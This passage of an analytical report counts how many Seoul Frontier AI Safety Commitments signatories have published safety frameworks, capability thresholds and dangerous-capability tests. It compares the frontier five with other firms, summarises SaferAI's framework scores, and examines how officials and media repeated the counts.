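| Published any related document | 14 | 70% | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Published a framework for severe risks | 12 | 60% | IBM, Samsung |
| Set capability thresholds | 9 | 45% | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
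| Promised full elicitation | 7 | 35% | Magic, xAI |

Naver drops out at capability thresholds. G42 stays in to the end, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Two of these numbers are open to dispute. Naver's July 2026 rewrite of its framework no longer names weapons or loss of control. If it has replaced the old text, Naver arguably drops out one step earlier, leaving eleven severe-risk frameworks (55%). The number with thresholds includes xAI because METR counts its numerical limits, although the company dropped its draft thresholds, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Without xAI, the number is eight (40%).

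A company also stays among the twelve on METR's list after it weakens its policy. METR's December 2025 comparison lists eight companies as having conditions for halting development, including Anthropic, based on version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3, published in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided similar pledges.

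METR compiled its table from what the companies wrote, and it gives a company credit for elicitation for saying it intends to run evaluations that don't underestimate the model. G42 is one of the seven because of a sentence in its framework, and would be even if it had never run a test.

Counting tests requires reading the documentation that companies publish with their models. The Future of Life Institute did this for one leading model from each of the nine developers in its index. It found dangerous capability tests in the documentation of five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The tests varied in quality, and the institute's expert reviewers gave the first three companies a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. One criticism of xAI was that it had no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

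Amazon wasn't in the index, but its reports on Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite bring the number of signatories with published tests to six, or 30%.

Z.ai is a borderline case. It reported that its model GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the software-vulnerability benchmark. The institute didn't count this as risk assessment, because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's skill. But Anthropic used the same benchmark to assess the hacking risk of its model Claude Opus 4.7, and Z.ai's staff had to run the same kind of test to get their score. If Z.ai's test counts, the total is seven (35%), and one of the seven has no safety framework.

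Six is a minimum, because the institute examined only seven of the twenty signatories. The other two developers it examined, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. Adding Amazon and the four companies at the centre of this question still leaves eight signatories: Microsoft, Cohere, NVIDIA, Magic, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Microsoft is the most likely of these to raise the total, because it has promised elicitation. If all eight had published tests, the total including Z.ai would be fifteen (75%), but that is very unlikely because four of them haven't published a framework.

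Companies may also run tests they don't publish, so the true number could be higher. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 promised to report detailed results of its capability evaluations to its governance board and executive committee at least every six months. If it has kept that promise since February 2025, it should have produced at least three internal reports.

Written thresholds do help predict which companies test. Of the nine companies that METR credits with thresholds, six have published tests. Among the other eleven, only Z.ai may have. But most of the nine are very large developers with strong models, and such companies would probably both write thresholds and run tests, whether or not one led to the other.

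### Which companies belong in the denominator?

The rates so far are out of all twenty signatories, who fall into two very different groups. Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because their models led the field when the study was written. Separating these five from the other fifteen changes the rates.

| | Frontier five | Other fifteen |
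|---|---|---|
| Published any related document | 5 (100%) | 9 (60%) |
| Published a framework for severe risks | 5 (100%) | 7 (47%) |
| Set capability thresholds, by METR's count | 5 (100%) | 4 (27%) |
| Promised full elicitation | 4 (80%) | 3 (20%) |
| Published tests, as far as is known | 5 (100%) | 1 (7%), or 2 (13%) with Z.ai |

The 30% testing rate for all signatories comes mostly from the leading companies. Among the companies behind them, the known rate is 7%. The Seoul duties to assess models and set thresholds cover only frontier models, and the five companies that clearly had such models all do this testing. Counting only those five would give a rate of 100%, but it wouldn't show that testing spread, because it leaves out the companies behind them, and three of the five already had safety frameworks before the summit.

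Counting companies that have nothing to test understates how far the practice has spread. Suppose ten companies sign a pledge, but only four of them train general-purpose models, and three of those four run dangerous capability tests. The testing rate is 30% among all signatories but 75% among the companies that could use the practice. Letting companies exclude themselves can overstate the spread instead. If the fourth developer decides that its own model is too weak to matter and asks to be left out of the calculation, the rate rises to 100%, although nobody has run another test.

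Among the actual signatories, removing companies for which testing is "not applicable" would change little. Most have trained a general-purpose model, including the two whose main business is hardware, Samsung (Gauss) and NVIDIA (Nemotron). If two signatories had no such model, excluding them would raise the rate from 30% to 33% (6 of 18). So companies with nothing to test can't explain the low rate among the followers.

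The share of companies that test also depends on which date's list of signatories is used. Of the original sixteen signatories, ten have published a framework for severe risks (63%) and six have published tests (38%). The four that joined in February 2025 were Magic and NVIDIA, which have frameworks, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which don't. Dividing METR's twelve by the sixteen companies in the original announcement gives 75%, which is wrong because Magic and NVIDIA are in the twelve but weren't in the sixteen.

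The rate also covers only signatories. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign and have not published such tests as far as the institute could find, lowers it to 27% (6 of 22). Adding other non-signatories might lower it further or raise it.

Which companies count as behind the frontier can also depend on how "frontier" is defined. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes models at the leading edge of a specialised field as well as general-purpose ones. Under that definition, a company with an ordinary chatbot would join the frontier if it built one of the best hacking models in the world, as Naver and LG intend to do, but the Seoul definition would exclude it.

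### How the twelve frameworks scored

METR's table records whether a framework contains an element. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, tried to measure how much each framework commits the company to. They compared the twelve frameworks that METR lists with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

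The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (met to the highest standard). A score of 25% meant the company had partly addressed the criterion, with little detail. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check any judgement.

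The marks were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Framework | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
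| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard from industries with decades of experience, so Anthropic's mark of 34% doesn't mean that it does a third of what is needed. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%.

G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon and xAI, all of which have published tests of their models. It ranked that high largely because of its governance score. It averaged about 20% on the other three groups, roughly the same as Google DeepMind's overall score. G42 scored 90% for promising outside audits, and Naver scored 90% on one governance criterion for giving its board or the board's risk committee the final decision. A company can make either promise without testing a model.

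The study discloses that SaferAI, like METR, helped write G42's framework. This makes G42's high place in both comparisons weaker evidence about G42 itself. It doesn't show that the scores were biased, since G42's advisers may have known what a good framework should contain.

The study also doesn't measure testing. The researchers graded only the frameworks, not model documentation, partly because large companies publish much more than small ones. They warn that a company may do more than it writes or fail to do what it promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without documentation of its tests, although it had promised to share the results. xAI published the documentation later.

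The frameworks of the six companies with published tests scored about 24% on average, and those of the other six scored about 15%. This rough comparison suggests that better frameworks and public testing tend to go together, but only loosely. G42 scored the same as the average company with published tests but has no documented test of its own model. xAI has published several rounds of tests but scored 16%, the same as NVIDIA.

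A company outside the frontier five scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations. Leading developers may have something to learn from smaller ones, or companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation currently fits G42, but it might not if G42 published a biology or hacking score.

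### Who used the larger numbers, and for what?

These documents inflate the count only if someone has treated a count of signatures or documents as a count of tests. Most writers who quoted the larger numbers did not do this.

The ITU made the clearest error when it described all sixteen original signatories, including Samsung, as "frontier-model developers". This makes the group at the frontier look about three times as large as it was. But the ITU used the number to describe what the companies had pledged, which was accurate, and didn't claim that they were all testing.

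Other writers cited the figure of sixteen to criticise the companies. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen shortly after the February 2025 deadline and reported that most had not fully kept the promise. Its list of failures included Meta and xAI, which METR counts among the twelve. The group said it worried that companies would improve their reputations by promising without following through. This is close to the charge of inflation, but it concerns what the companies gain and doesn't show that anyone miscounted them.

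One early count of published frameworks was too low. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks and that another thirteen companies intended to. These add up to the sixteen signatories, so the three researchers must have counted Naver among the thirteen, although it had published its framework in June. Perhaps they hadn't seen it, or didn't think it qualified. They used the numbers to argue that outsiders should scrutinise the frameworks, and counting Naver's would have slightly strengthened their case.

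Official reports mostly put the number of companies with safety frameworks at twelve. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) stated that the number had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve, and that the frameworks describe tests and safeguards that developers "intend to implement" as their models improve. In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025. Neither figure counts the companies that test.

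The wording became looser as others repeated it. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) repeated the doubling and the figure of twelve, but its short summary left out the point about intentions. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, stated that twelve companies had published their frameworks "in 2025", but at least four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver) had done so earlier, so at most eight could have been new that year. The department also warned that implementation "can be mixed". CADE's summary of the 2026 report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, replaced the number with "many companies".

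None of these sources states that twelve, sixteen or twenty companies test for dangerous capabilities. But a reader who takes "twelve companies have safety frameworks" to mean that twelve companies test their models would count twice as many as the public evidence supports.

IBM's and Samsung's documents contribute almost nothing to that error, because the number officials repeat already excludes them. The error comes from the six companies among the twelve that have no known published tests: Naver, G42, Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA and Microsoft. A stricter reading of the texts would remove Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA from the count because they set no capability thresholds, but it couldn't remove G42, whose framework meets all of METR's criteria.
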